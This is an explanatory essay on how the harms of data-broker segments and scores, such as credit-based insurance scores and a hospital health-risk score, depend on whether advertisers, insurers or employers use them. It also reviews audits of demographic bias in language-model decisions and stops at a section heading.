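# One Score, Many Buyers: How the Harms of Data-Analytics Products Depend on Their Use in Advertising, Insurance and Hiring

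## What is a data-scoring product, and who buys it?

A data-scoring product is a prediction about a person that one company (the *seller*) makes and another (the *buyer*) pays for. It may be a *score*, which is a number or category that a model assigns to a person, such as an estimate of how likely someone is to repay a debt. It may also be a *segment*, which is a marketing category into which a company sorts people, such as "Dog Owner". The buyer applies the product to people, most of whom have never dealt with the seller or heard of it.

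Nobody has a full list of these products. *Consumer Protection* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviewed the websites of 49 scores and sorted their uses into eight kinds: marketing, debt collection, fraud prevention, health care administration, higher education, insurance, legal due diligence and criminal justice. The products included one that estimates whether a patient will take prescribed medicine and another that predicts whether a student will leave college. GAO could not say how many other uses exist because businesses may have no duty to disclose that they use a score.

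*Data Brokers* (2014), a study of nine companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, illustrates why the buyer matters. Data brokers gather personal information from many sources and sell it, or sell what they infer from it. One consumer segment they offered was "Diabetes Interest". A maker of sugar-free food could use it to offer people discounts, but an insurer could use it to class the same people as higher risks. Similarly, a motorcycle dealer might send coupons to people in the "Biker Enthusiasts" segment, while an insurer might infer that they behave riskily. The FTC presented both insurance uses as possibilities and named no insurer that had acted on either segment.

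### From a shopping basket to a score

The nine brokers in the FTC study began by collecting data from government records (voter rolls, property deeds, court files, hunting licences), public web pages and, above all, other brokers. Retailers and catalogue firms supplied details of what people bought, when, for how much and how they paid, including purchases of items for people with disabilities or orthopaedic conditions. One outside supplier had modelled the purchase history of 190 million people across more than 2,600 merchants. Seven of the nine brokers also traded data with each other, and the FTC concluded that a consumer would find it virtually impossible to trace a given fact to its origin.

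The seller infers new facts from the raw ones, such as an interest in boating from a boating licence, or loyalty to Ford from two Ford purchases.

A seller can define a segment with a simple rule. In the FTC's example, "Soccer Moms" might be all women aged 21 to 45 with children who bought sporting goods in the past two years. The seller can also fit a statistical model. To find people who will want camping gear, it identifies the traits shared by customers who bought some last year and looks for those traits in everyone else in its database. The outcome that a developer trains a model to predict, here a purchase of camping gear, is the *target variable*. Some developers use machine learning that keeps adjusting the model as circumstances change, which the GAO auditors considered less transparent than a well-documented set of rules.

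The model is a function *f* that turns a person's data *x* into a score *s* = *f*(*x*), often an estimate of the probability that the target variable *y* will be true of them. The buyer picks a *threshold* *t* and treats people with *s* ≥ *t* differently from the rest. The seller decides what the score predicts, and the buyer decides where to set the threshold and what happens to people on either side of it. A college can set a threshold on a dropout score and send the students who reach it to a counsellor. A company that checks identities can require five correct answers out of six from a customer with a high fraud score, and only three from a customer with a low score.

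The choice of target variable matters as much as the threshold. The GAO auditors described "total-cost" health scores, which use a patient's past medical costs to estimate future health risk. Costs are easy to count, but a sick person who seldom sees a doctor has low costs and may get a low score.

The FTC did not say how the "Diabetes Interest" segment was built, but either method could produce it. A rule might include anyone who buys sugar-free sweets and subscribes to a magazine about diabetes. A model might start with people who answered an advertisement for glucose meters and identify others with similar data. Either way, a woman who shops for her diabetic father could well end up in the segment. The label is accurate because she is interested in diabetes, and a food company loses very little by sending her a coupon. But an insurer that treated the label as a diagnosis would wrongly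 conclude that she has diabetes.

Sellers also match data to people more or less carefully, depending on how they expect buyers to use the product. For marketing, a name and address may be enough, and some brokers in the FTC study accepted near matches. If a source reported that Jane Doe of 123 Main Street liked golf, and the broker's file held a Jane Dae at that address, the broker added the interest in golf to Jane Dae's record. Sellers of identity checks may also require the driving licence and Social Security number to match. Some brokers told their clients that the data were only as accurate as the sources, and accepted no responsibility for validating them. Loosely matched or unvalidated data are tolerable for golf advertisements but a poor basis for any decision that depends on having the right person. A buyer cannot tell from a segment's name which standard the seller applied.

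### What the buyer receives

The simplest format is a list. The buyer names the traits it wants, such as an interest in gourmet cooking among people in one region, and the seller returns names with postal addresses, telephone numbers or email addresses. In a "data append", the buyer sends in its own customer file and the seller adds columns to it. The brokers in the FTC study offered many columns, including "Diabetes Interest", household income, gambling and a smoker in the household. This format matters for the diabetes case because the label goes into the buyer's own records, next to whatever the buyer already knows about that customer.

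In online advertising, the seller can deliver the buyer's advertisements itself. It finds the members of a segment among a website's registered users and places a cookie, a small identifying file, in their browsers when they log in. It can then show them the advertisements on other sites. The industry calls this "onboarding".

Other buyers pay for a score on each person. Marketing scores rank a company's customers by how likely they are to respond to an offer, and the FTC noted that companies could use them to set the level of service a customer gets. A seller of fraud checks returns a number with codes that explain it, such as a code indicating that the Social Security number belongs to someone who has died. Some scores arrive while the customer is still completing the purchase, and GAO auditors found that companies make final decisions based on some of these without human review. A seller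 can also license the software or give the buyer online access to the model, so that the buyer can score its own applicants or policyholders. The seller may then know very little about the people being scored.

### Three product groups, and the size of the trade

The FTC sorted the nine brokers' products into three groups, which together brought in just under $427 million in 2012.

| Product group | Typical use | Brokers selling it (of nine) | Revenue in 2012 |
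|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Choosing who gets an offer, and through which channel | 5 | $196 million |
| Risk mitigation | Checking identity and spotting fraud | 4 | $178 million |
| People search | Looking up a person's records, relatives or past addresses | 3 | $53 million |

These figures are old, and they were incomplete even at the time. The FTC had not asked about business covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on information that companies use to judge eligibility for credit, insurance or employment, so the totals leave out the products that affect people's lives most directly. This is probably also why employers have no row of their own in the FTC's chart of client types. Insurers do have a row. They bought four of the six kinds of product in the chart, while lenders and retailers bought all six. *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), a report by the Joint Economic Committee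 Minority, the committee's Democratic staff in the US Congress, gives a newer and broader definition. It lists employment and tenant screening, along with marketing and identity checks, among the ordinary purposes for which brokers sell data.

Recent figures are mostly counts of companies. California requires data brokers to register, and its registry listed more than 500 brokers in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). By October it listed more than 650, according to *DROP FAQ* (2026), a guide from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. The list includes General Motors and T-Mobile, which fits what CIPL (2026), an industry-backed privacy think tank, argues: companies with their own customers also trade in data to some extent.

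Some of that growth probably reflects changes in the law more than changes in the market. Bloomberg Law's *Data Broker Rules from Regulators May Catch Businesses Off Guard* (2026) explained that legislators and regulators have widened the definition of a data broker. Sign-ups also rose after California's regulator created an enforcement strike force. The number of brokers is only a rough guide to the number of score sellers, since merchants and credit bureaus make scores too.

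CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) calls data brokerage "a billion-dollar industry" but gives no more precise dollar figure. Breaches give a better sense of the industry's reach. According to the Joint Economic Committee Minority, hackers broke into one broker, National Public Data, in 2023 and exposed records on an estimated 270 million Americans, nearly eight in ten.

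The registry is less useful for identifying buyers. CalPrivacy's guidance to brokers lists the federal government, state governments, law enforcement, foreign actors and developers of generative AI as recipients. It does not list insurers or employers, so a Californian in a "Diabetes Interest" segment cannot learn from the brokers' answers whether either has bought the label.

### Dual-use and its neighbours

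In export control, "dual-use" describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a thermal camera that a fire brigade or an army could carry. Applied to data products, the term means one product whose uses have very different consequences for the person it describes. Both uses can be civilian, and both can occur within one company, since an insurer advertises as well as underwrites. A change in how a data product is used is harder to control than the export of a camera, which a customs officer can stop at the border, because a segment is a column in a file that another department can open and use for a different purpose.

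*Secondary use*, a related term, means using data or a trained model for a purpose other than the original one. A supermarket that records purchases to run a loyalty card and later sells the records to a broker is putting them to a secondary use. The segment the broker builds from them is dual-use if it could be sold to either a food maker or an insurer.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, preferences or performance at work. A broker whose software puts a shopper in the category "Diabetes Interest" because of the groceries she buys is profiling her, even if no buyer acts on the result.

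A *proxy* is a variable that stands in for another, often a protected trait such as race or sex, because the two correlate. A home address can be a proxy for race. Several variables can also form a proxy together. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, told the GAO auditors that variables such as where people buy groceries or went to college may together indicate race even when no single one does.

*Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group produces a markedly worse outcome for that group. An employer that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their work history will probably reject more women than men, even though its rule does not mention sex.

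The *four-fifths rule* is a US rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring. An assessor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a result below 80% as a warning sign. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women meet an employer's threshold on a score. The ratio is 42/60, or 70%, which is below the 80% mark. If the employer lowers the threshold so that 90 men and 80 women meet it, the ratio rises to 89%, although the score itself hasn't changed. The rule comes from federal guidelines on hiring tests. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, plans to rescind part of those guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final action for November 2026.

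## Why can the same score do different harm in different hands?

If a seller delivers the same file, with the same mistakes, to a food company and an insurer, the harm will differ because the two buyers do different things to the people in it. A mistake may do a person no harm or a great deal. The buyer may act on almost everyone or only a few, and it may need to know something other than what the model predicts. The harm also depends on whether a person can find out about the decision and do anything about it.

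### What a mistake costs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people (5%) have diabetes, and a "Diabetes Interest" segment is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the segment includes, here 45 of the 50. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves out, here 855 of the 950, so it wrongly includes the other 95. Only 45 of the 140 people in the segment (32%) therefore have diabetes. Most of the labels are wrong, even though both rates are 90%, because people without diabetes outnumber people with it by 19 to 1.

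For an advertiser, 32% is a good hit rate, more than six times what it would get by mailing people at random. Suppose a coupon costs £1 to send and earns £6 on average from a recipient with diabetes and nothing from anyone else. Mailing the segment costs £140 and brings in £270. Mailing 140 people at random would bring in £42. The 95 people in the segment without diabetes get a coupon they don't need.

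Now suppose an insurer adds £300 a year to the premium of everyone in the segment. It overcharges the same 95 people by a total of £28,500 a year. The advertiser pays for its mistakes in wasted postage, so it has a reason to want a better list, but the insurer makes money from its mistakes, at least until the overcharged customers leave.

The accuracy a buyer needs from a segment depends on these costs. If a buyer gains *b* from acting on a correct label and loses *c* from acting on a wrong one, acting is profitable when the label's chance of being correct exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). For the coupon, *b* is £5 and *c* is £1, so the chance must exceed about 17%. If the insurer had to refund each wrong surcharge and pay £900 in compensation, *b* would be £300 and *c* £900, so the chance would have to exceed 75%. The segment would then be far too inaccurate for the insurer to use. Without that liability,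 the insurer has little reason to care how many of its surcharges are wrong.

The segment also misses five people who have diabetes. They miss out on a coupon if an advertiser uses the segment, but avoid a surcharge if an insurer does. If a health plan used it to offer free check-ups, these five would be harmed, while the 95 would waste an hour at a clinic. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison between hiring and criminal justice in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. A CV screen that wrongly rejects a candidate ends her application, whereas one that wrongly passes her gives the employer a little extra work. In a criminal case, a wrong prediction of high risk can keep someone locked up. A buyer cannot tell from overall accuracy which kind of mistake to worry about.

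### Where the buyer sets the threshold

Suppose that two groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations below the other's. (In a normal distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, so the groups overlap heavily.) If the threshold lies *t* standard deviations from the better-placed group's average, the ratio of the two selection rates is

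(1 − Φ(*t* + 0.3)) / (1 − Φ(*t*)),

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *t*.

A buyer that wants to avoid only the worst risks might reject the bottom 10% of the better-placed group. That threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the group's average but only 0.98 below the other group's, so 90% of the first group and 83.7% of the second pass. An employer that wants only the top 5% of the better-placed group sets its threshold far into the upper tail, where the same small gap between the groups' averages matters much more.

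| Better-placed group accepted | Other group accepted | Selection ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 | Pass |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 | Fail |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 | Fail |

The ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates drops below 0.8 once the buyer accepts fewer than about 59% of the higher-scoring group. A seller that tests its score with a lenient buyer could therefore report a pass that would not hold for a selective one. Even the lenient buyer rejects the lower-scoring group 1.6 times as often as the other (16.3% against 10%). The four-fifths rule does not reflect this difference because it compares acceptance rates.

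An insurer that accepts everyone and uses the score to set prices has no threshold. If the premium rises by £100 for each standard deviation drop in score, the lower-scoring group pays £30 more on average. The four-fifths rule cannot detect this gap because there are no selection rates to compare.

Failing the rule is only the first step in deciding whether a hiring test is unlawful under US disparate-impact law, as Selbst and colleagues explained. The employer can respond that the test is job-related and necessary to its business. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

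People who use a score can also shift its threshold without meaning to. Selbst and colleagues discussed scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. A seller might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if courts use its thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But judges follow such recommendations inconsistently, and a judge who overrides some of them in effect moves the threshold. If she overrides them more often for one group, the guarantee may no longer hold.

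Tests of language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on hiring decisions provide some experimental evidence that selectivity matters. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found no measurable racial gap when models gave reasons for their decisions about applicants to a named company. A gap favouring Black candidates returned when the prompt also described the employer as highly selective, so selectivity can widen a gap in either direction. This is weaker evidence than changing the threshold on a fixed score would provide, because the added description may have changed how the models judged every applicant.

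### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A score may predict what it was built to predict and still mislead a buyer who needs to know something else. For example, a score that predicts who will answer advertisements for glucose meters can correctly identify a carer who doesn't have diabetes. That prediction is useful to the company selling the meters but would mislead an insurer that uses the score to identify people with diabetes.

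*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-measured case of this mismatch, a commercial health score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care programme. The programme gave people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

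The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They checked whether the score was calibrated across the two groups, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome: E[*y* | *s*, Black] = E[*y* | *s*, White], where *s* is the score and *y* is an outcome the tester chooses.

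Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of costs made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues identified barriers such as transport and work, along with distrust and discrimination in medical care, as likely reasons for the lower costs.

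To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The hospital used the score for the purpose its maker intended, but the study tested the score against two purposes. An insurer's finance department could have relied on it about equally for both groups when forecasting next year's bills, while the hospital could not rely on it equally for its own purpose.

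Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target variable. They looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
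| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with no change to the inputs or the method. The maker repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the maker tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Statisticians call this kind of error *label bias*, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) treats the hospital score as a well-known example.

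A similar confusion can arise when a buyer uses a language model, because the model can answer both "who is likely to get the job?" and "who should get it?". In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) asked six models both kinds of question about 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario had two equally qualified people from different demographic groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally in 79% of scenarios when asked to decide, but in about 24% when asked to predict. Most predictions that separated the pair favoured the historically privileged person, which may accurately describe how employers behave. An employer that took such a prediction as advice would repeat the discrimination it described.

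The models differed a lot. GPT-5.5 mostly gave equal verdicts to both questions, so confusing the questions would matter less for that model. In hiring and housing, the average difference between the two framings disappeared, but those prompts also told the models to pick one person when deciding. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the subject.

### The portability trap

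Selbst and colleagues called moving a tool from one social setting to another without seeing how it may mislead or do harm there the *portability trap*. They traced it to the way programmers learn to work, which is to value reusable code and, in machine learning, to group problems by their mathematical form. Whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or a recruit will turn out badly are all yes-or-no questions, so one method appears to suit all three.

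To make a tool fair in a court, a developer has to make assumptions about how judges behave, which errors matter most and what counts as equal treatment. The better those assumptions fit the court, the less reason there is to expect them to fit an employer. The tool may not even transfer to another court if local concerns about fairness differ enough.

Engineers have methods for adapting a model to new data, but Selbst and colleagues argued that these methods capture too little of a new setting because they treat it as a change in the statistical pattern of inputs and outcomes. The diabetes example supports this argument. The food company and the insurer could be looking at the same 1,000 people with the same data. Their uses would then differ only in what happens to the 95, so there would be no statistical change to correct.

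The paper offers an argument but no measurements of its own. The hospital study supports the argument in one respect, since a sound cost forecast was biased when used as a guide to need. But the 84% reduction suggests that a developer can repair much of the damage once it knows how the score is used and has data on the right outcome. A seller that doesn't know how its buyers use the score can't make that repair.

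Buyers have many opportunities to cause harm by reusing a score they already have for a different purpose. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) quotes a US health payer that uses algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management, actuarial work and marketing to members. The quotation is about algorithms in general and does not establish that any one score was used for all these purposes.

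### Seeing, contesting and escaping the decision

The woman who is in the "Diabetes Interest" segment because she shops for her diabetic father can see some uses of the segment more easily than others. If a food company sends her a coupon, she sees it and can throw it away. If an insurer raises her premium, she sees the price but probably not the segment behind it. If an employer rejects her, she knows little except that she didn't get the job. If a company uses the segment to leave her out of an offer, she sees nothing. That loss may be trivial, but even when it isn't, she doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

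To contest a decision, someone needs a reason they can check. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models on real US mortgage applications, raises several unsettled questions. If a model writes the reason for a refusal, must the lender be able to trace it to something in the application? What should happen when the model gives the reason as "Other"? Who is accountable when a lender relies on another company's model? The last question also applies to bought-in scores, since the buyer may not know how the model works.

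A human reviewer could catch mistakes on behalf of the person being scored, but the hospital study is discouraging. Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those whom a health-based model ranked as sickest within each band of scores. The doctors corrected very little of the bias, even though they had access to each patient's records.

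The harm a score does depends partly on whether people can avoid its effects by going elsewhere. A customer whom one insurer overcharges can switch to another, unless the second insurer has bought the same segment. Job applicants have the same difficulty when many employers share one model. When companies use a score to target coupons, people have no harm to avoid.

### One model, several kinds of decision

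If a model had the same faults in every use, buyers could use a test in one market to predict its faults in the others. Researchers can easily check whether a language model's faults are the same across uses by giving it a loan application, a CV and an insurance claim, and changing only the applicant's race, sex or age in each.

In an early study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, approve a mortgage or make a job offer. Each came in 135 versions, covering every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for a total of 9,450 questions. They compared the probability that the model assigned to "yes" in each version with the probability for a 60-year-old white man. Claude 2.0 was more favourable to women,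 non-binary people and people who were not white, and less favourable to people over 60. This pattern mostly held across the 70 decisions, but it weakened when only names signalled race and gender. It shrank greatly when the prompt stated that discrimination was illegal or told the model to think about how to avoid it.

The test required "yes" to be the good outcome for the person, but *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) identified two scenarios in which it was not, including one that asked whether to suspend a user's account permanently. That paper dropped five scenarios in total and noted that human raters had seen only 29 of the 70.

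A more serious problem is that language models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) reran the 70 scenarios on two versions of Llama 3.1 and added a control, a harmless rewording that changed about as much text as the demographic edit. The raw effects resembled those in Claude 2.0, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons had a significantly larger effect than the rewording. This doesn't overturn the result for Claude 2.0, a different model, but it means that a raw gap is not enough to establish bias.

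Results from newer tests are mixed on whether a bias carries over from one use to another. The strongest evidence that it does is Chupilkin's *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), in which eighteen models rated the same 32 demographic profiles for a loan, a job interview and a flat, producing 17,280 ratings. On average, women, Black applicants and people with degrees scored higher in all three settings. Being Black rather than White raised ratings by 0.94 points out of 100 in credit, 1.14 in hiring and 1.62 in housing. Non-Western citizenship had a less consistent effect. It lowered credit ratings by 0.61 points, although that estimate could be due to chance, and raised hiring ratings by 0.20.

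Tests that signal race through names have found much less. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model approved 27.27% of credit applications with typically White names and 27.13% of otherwise identical ones with typically Black names. Chupilkin's results may differ because his prompts stated each applicant's race outright. Claude 2.0 also reacted less to names than to explicit labels. This matters for score buyers because a CV usually carries a name, whereas a customer file with appended data can state a person's traits directly.

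*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found significant group differences only in hiring, but it may have had too little data to detect them in lending and triage. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from four models across the three tasks, again with names as the signal. The differences were small and survived correction in four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt tested. The researchers used 24 sets of profiles for hiring and 12 for the other tasks, and none of the four results was significant on the first 12 hiring sets.

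One of the four models, a version of Claude Sonnet, also illustrates the threshold problem. Its average scores for the highest and lowest groups were less than three points apart on a 100-point scale, yet it advanced 64.6% of candidates with names typical of Black women and 50% of those with names typical of White men. The second rate is 0.77 times the first, just below the four-fifths mark. The test used only 24 invented profiles, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat real applicants.

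The amount of bias can also vary with the task. *FairLens* (2026) tested eight models that interpret both images and text, and used another language model to judge whether their answers were biased. For male subjects, the average rate of biased answers was 18.6% in hiring, 13.5% in legal tasks and 7.0% in healthcare. For female subjects, the rates were 15.1%, 11.4% and 6.1%. A buyer who used the healthcare rate to estimate bias in hiring would have underestimated it by more than half.

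Insurance is missing from most of these recent comparisons. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) comes closest. It added an invented race field to the descriptions of 100,000 insurance policies and found that a language model's numerical summaries of the policies changed when they should not have. The paper describes this as a stress test and makes no claim about whether real premiums are fair. The hiring and lending results don't show whether a model is safe for pricing insurance.

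### Defects that matter whoever buys

Some faults are in the product before anyone buys it, so a regulator that looked only at how buyers use it would miss them.

Some harms don't depend on what a buyer does with the data. Unlawful collection is the clearest example. A broker that illegally obtains a woman's pharmacy records wrongs her at that moment, even if the only buyer just sends her a coupon. Storing the records also exposes her to theft, as the National Public Data breach showed. A harmful use can add to both harms.

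Instability is another fault that buyers share. When Yang and colleagues reworded one sentence in each of 919 medical questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.1% of them. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Bhargava and colleagues found that all six models they studied also favoured whichever candidate came first when they had to choose between two equally qualified people. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first had an effect on their rankings at least comparable to the largest demographic effect. A food company that ranks households for a mailing and an employer that ranks applicants would both get partly arbitrary results.

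Inaccuracy is bad for every buyer too, but its effects on people still differ. Suppose the diabetes segment were 50% sensitive and 50% specific. It would flag 500 of the 1,000 people, and 25 of them would have diabetes, no better than picking names at random. The advertiser would spend £500 on coupons, earn £150 and probably stop buying the segment. The insurer would have no such immediate reason to notice the fault, because it would overcharge 475 people and collect the money.

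A seller can't always make a score more accurate for every buyer at once. In the hospital experiments, the model trained on chronic conditions was the best at finding sick patients, but the 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for only 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the model trained on costs. A seller that switched every customer to the chronic-conditions model would improve the score for the hospital and make it worse for a finance department forecasting its bills.

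## What do documented cases of one data source serving several buyers show?

Credit histories are the clearest example of one data source with many kinds of buyer. They began as a tool for lenders. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that landlords and employers increasingly consult them too. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) add insurers, utilities and mobile phone companies.

These buyers want to know different things. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and a motor insurer how much it will pay in claims. It is less clear what an employer hopes to learn. One clue is that US states that restrict credit checks in hiring typically exempt jobs in which a worker could embezzle, commit fraud or steal from customers, as *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* explains. Legislators apparently think that money trouble can indicate dishonesty,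 or at least temptation.

### From loan scores to insurance scores

Fair Isaac, which makes the best-known US credit score, introduced a credit-based score for home insurers in 1993 and one for motor insurers in 1995. A rival, ChoicePoint, introduced its own at about the same time. This history comes from the FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study Congress ordered in 2003.

These companies built new models for insurance rather than simply reselling the lending score. They took old policies with known losses, looked up each customer's credit file as it stood when the policy began and trained a model to predict the losses. The inputs were much the same as for a loan: missed payments, bankruptcies, how close people were to their credit limits, recent applications for credit and the age of their accounts. The target variable was new, and most developers used the *loss ratio*, which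 is claims paid divided by premiums received. A customer who pays $800 in premiums and claims $2,400 has a loss ratio of 3. Since the premium already reflects age and driving record, a model that predicts this ratio captures what the credit file adds to those factors.

Insurers adopted the scores quickly. By 2007, the 15 largest US motor insurers, which held 72% of the market, all used them. Hawaii, however, banned their use by statute, and California and Massachusetts effectively banned it through their control of rates.

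### Do the scores predict claims?

The FTC obtained data from five insurers that together had 27% of the motor market, covering policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The data included a ChoicePoint score for the first person named on each policy. The agency added race and ethnicity from Social Security records and the median income of each customer's neighbourhood, then sorted customers into ten equal groups by score.

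For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much per year on customers in the lowest-scoring tenth as on those in the highest-scoring tenth. The ratio was still 1.7 after the FTC controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors. People with low scores made more claims, but their claims were no larger, except under comprehensive cover, which pays for theft and vandalism among other things.

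A score can separate groups well and still be a poor guide to any one driver. In the lowest-scoring tenth, insurers received 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, more than twice the rate in the highest tenth. At least 88 of those 100 cars had no collision claim that year. The score is still useful to an insurer, which charges everyone in the group based on the group's average. But someone who used a low score to predict that a particular delivery driver would crash that year would be wrong most of the time.

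The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and allied consumer groups attacked the study, complaining that the FTC endorsed the scores without explaining why credit should be related to crashes. By that logic, they said, an insurer could price by hair colour. The FTC had conceded that it could not tell which of several explanations, if any, was right. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that the groups also compared the study to tobacco research using data picked by tobacco companies. One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented.

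The complaint about the data is partly justified. The FTC checked the insurers' figures against an industry-wide claims database, and low scorers again cost more. But ChoicePoint, which made the score, also owned that database, and the customers were still the ones the five insurers had supplied. In the six months after the study period, collision costs varied much less with score. Texas's insurance regulator provided better evidence when it studied six large insurers in 2004 and 2005 on the state legislature's orders. It also found that low scorers cost more, for both cars and homes. The finding that scores predict claims on average seems fairly secure, but the insurance policies the FTC studied are a quarter of a century old, so it is less clear how strongly the scores predict claims today.

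### Who paid more?

Black and Hispanic customers had much lower scores than others.

| Group | Median customer's place among all scores (percentile) | Share in the lowest-scoring tenth | Change in average predicted claims when insurers use scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 23rd | 26% | +10% |
| Hispanic | 32nd | 19% | +4.2% |
| Asian | 52nd | about 10% | −4.9% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54th | about 10% | −1.6% |

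Neighbourhood income, age and sex explained little of the gap. With all three held constant, the median African American customer rose only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th. The averages also hide a lot of variation within each group. Using the score raised predicted claims for 64% of African American customers and lowered them for about a third.

The FTC then tested whether the score was merely a proxy for race. Such a proxy would lose its predictive power in a model that included race. When the agency added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model, the increase for African Americans fell from 10% to 8.9%, and the increase for Hispanics from 4.2% to 3.5%. Scores also predicted claims within the group of Hispanic customers, which a pure proxy for ethnicity could not do.

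A score can pass a proxy test and still have a large disparate impact. Suppose premiums follow predicted claims exactly, and African American customers would pay $1,000 on average without scores and $1,100 with them. The proxy effect accounts for $11 of the extra $100, so removing it would leave the other $89. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims as well with smaller racial gaps, but it acknowledged that someone else might succeed.

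### Credit reports in hiring

Employers usually see a version of the credit report without a score and decide for themselves how to interpret it. Because there is no model to test, economists have instead studied what happens to people when information disappears from their reports.

Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, used a quirk of US bankruptcy. People who file under Chapter 13, and repay some of their debts under a plan, lose the bankruptcy flag on their credit report after seven years. People who file under Chapter 7, and have most debts cancelled, keep it for ten. For three years one group has a clean report and the other doesn't. The researchers compared how each group's fortunes changed:

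effect = (Chapter 13 after − Chapter 13 before) − (Chapter 7 after − Chapter 7 before).

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups alike, such as a recession. The data covered several hundred thousand people from 2002 to 2011.

Losing the flag led to large increases in credit limits and borrowing but made very little difference to employment or earnings. Working-paper versions called the job effect a "precise zero", and the published paper calls it economically small.

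Dobbie and colleagues offered two reasons why the flag mattered so much to lenders and so little to employers. In the 2016 version, they suggested that lenders rely mainly on credit reports, while employers have interviews, references and much else to go on. In the 2017 version, they also found that, among people with similar basic characteristics, those with a hidden bankruptcy (one whose flag had gone) were much more likely to get into trouble with credit. A hidden bankruptcy did not predict how people would do at work, so employers lost no useful information by ignoring the flag.

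This is good evidence about old bankruptcies but weaker evidence about recent debts, because a flag that disappears after seven years was already out of date to an employer. Bos and colleagues studied Swedish pawnshop borrowers with more recent arrears and found that an extra year of negative information on file lowered employment by about three percentage points. The two results are compatible if employers care about current money trouble and discount older trouble, but the countries and the borrowers differ too much to be sure.

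### When a ban takes away a useful signal

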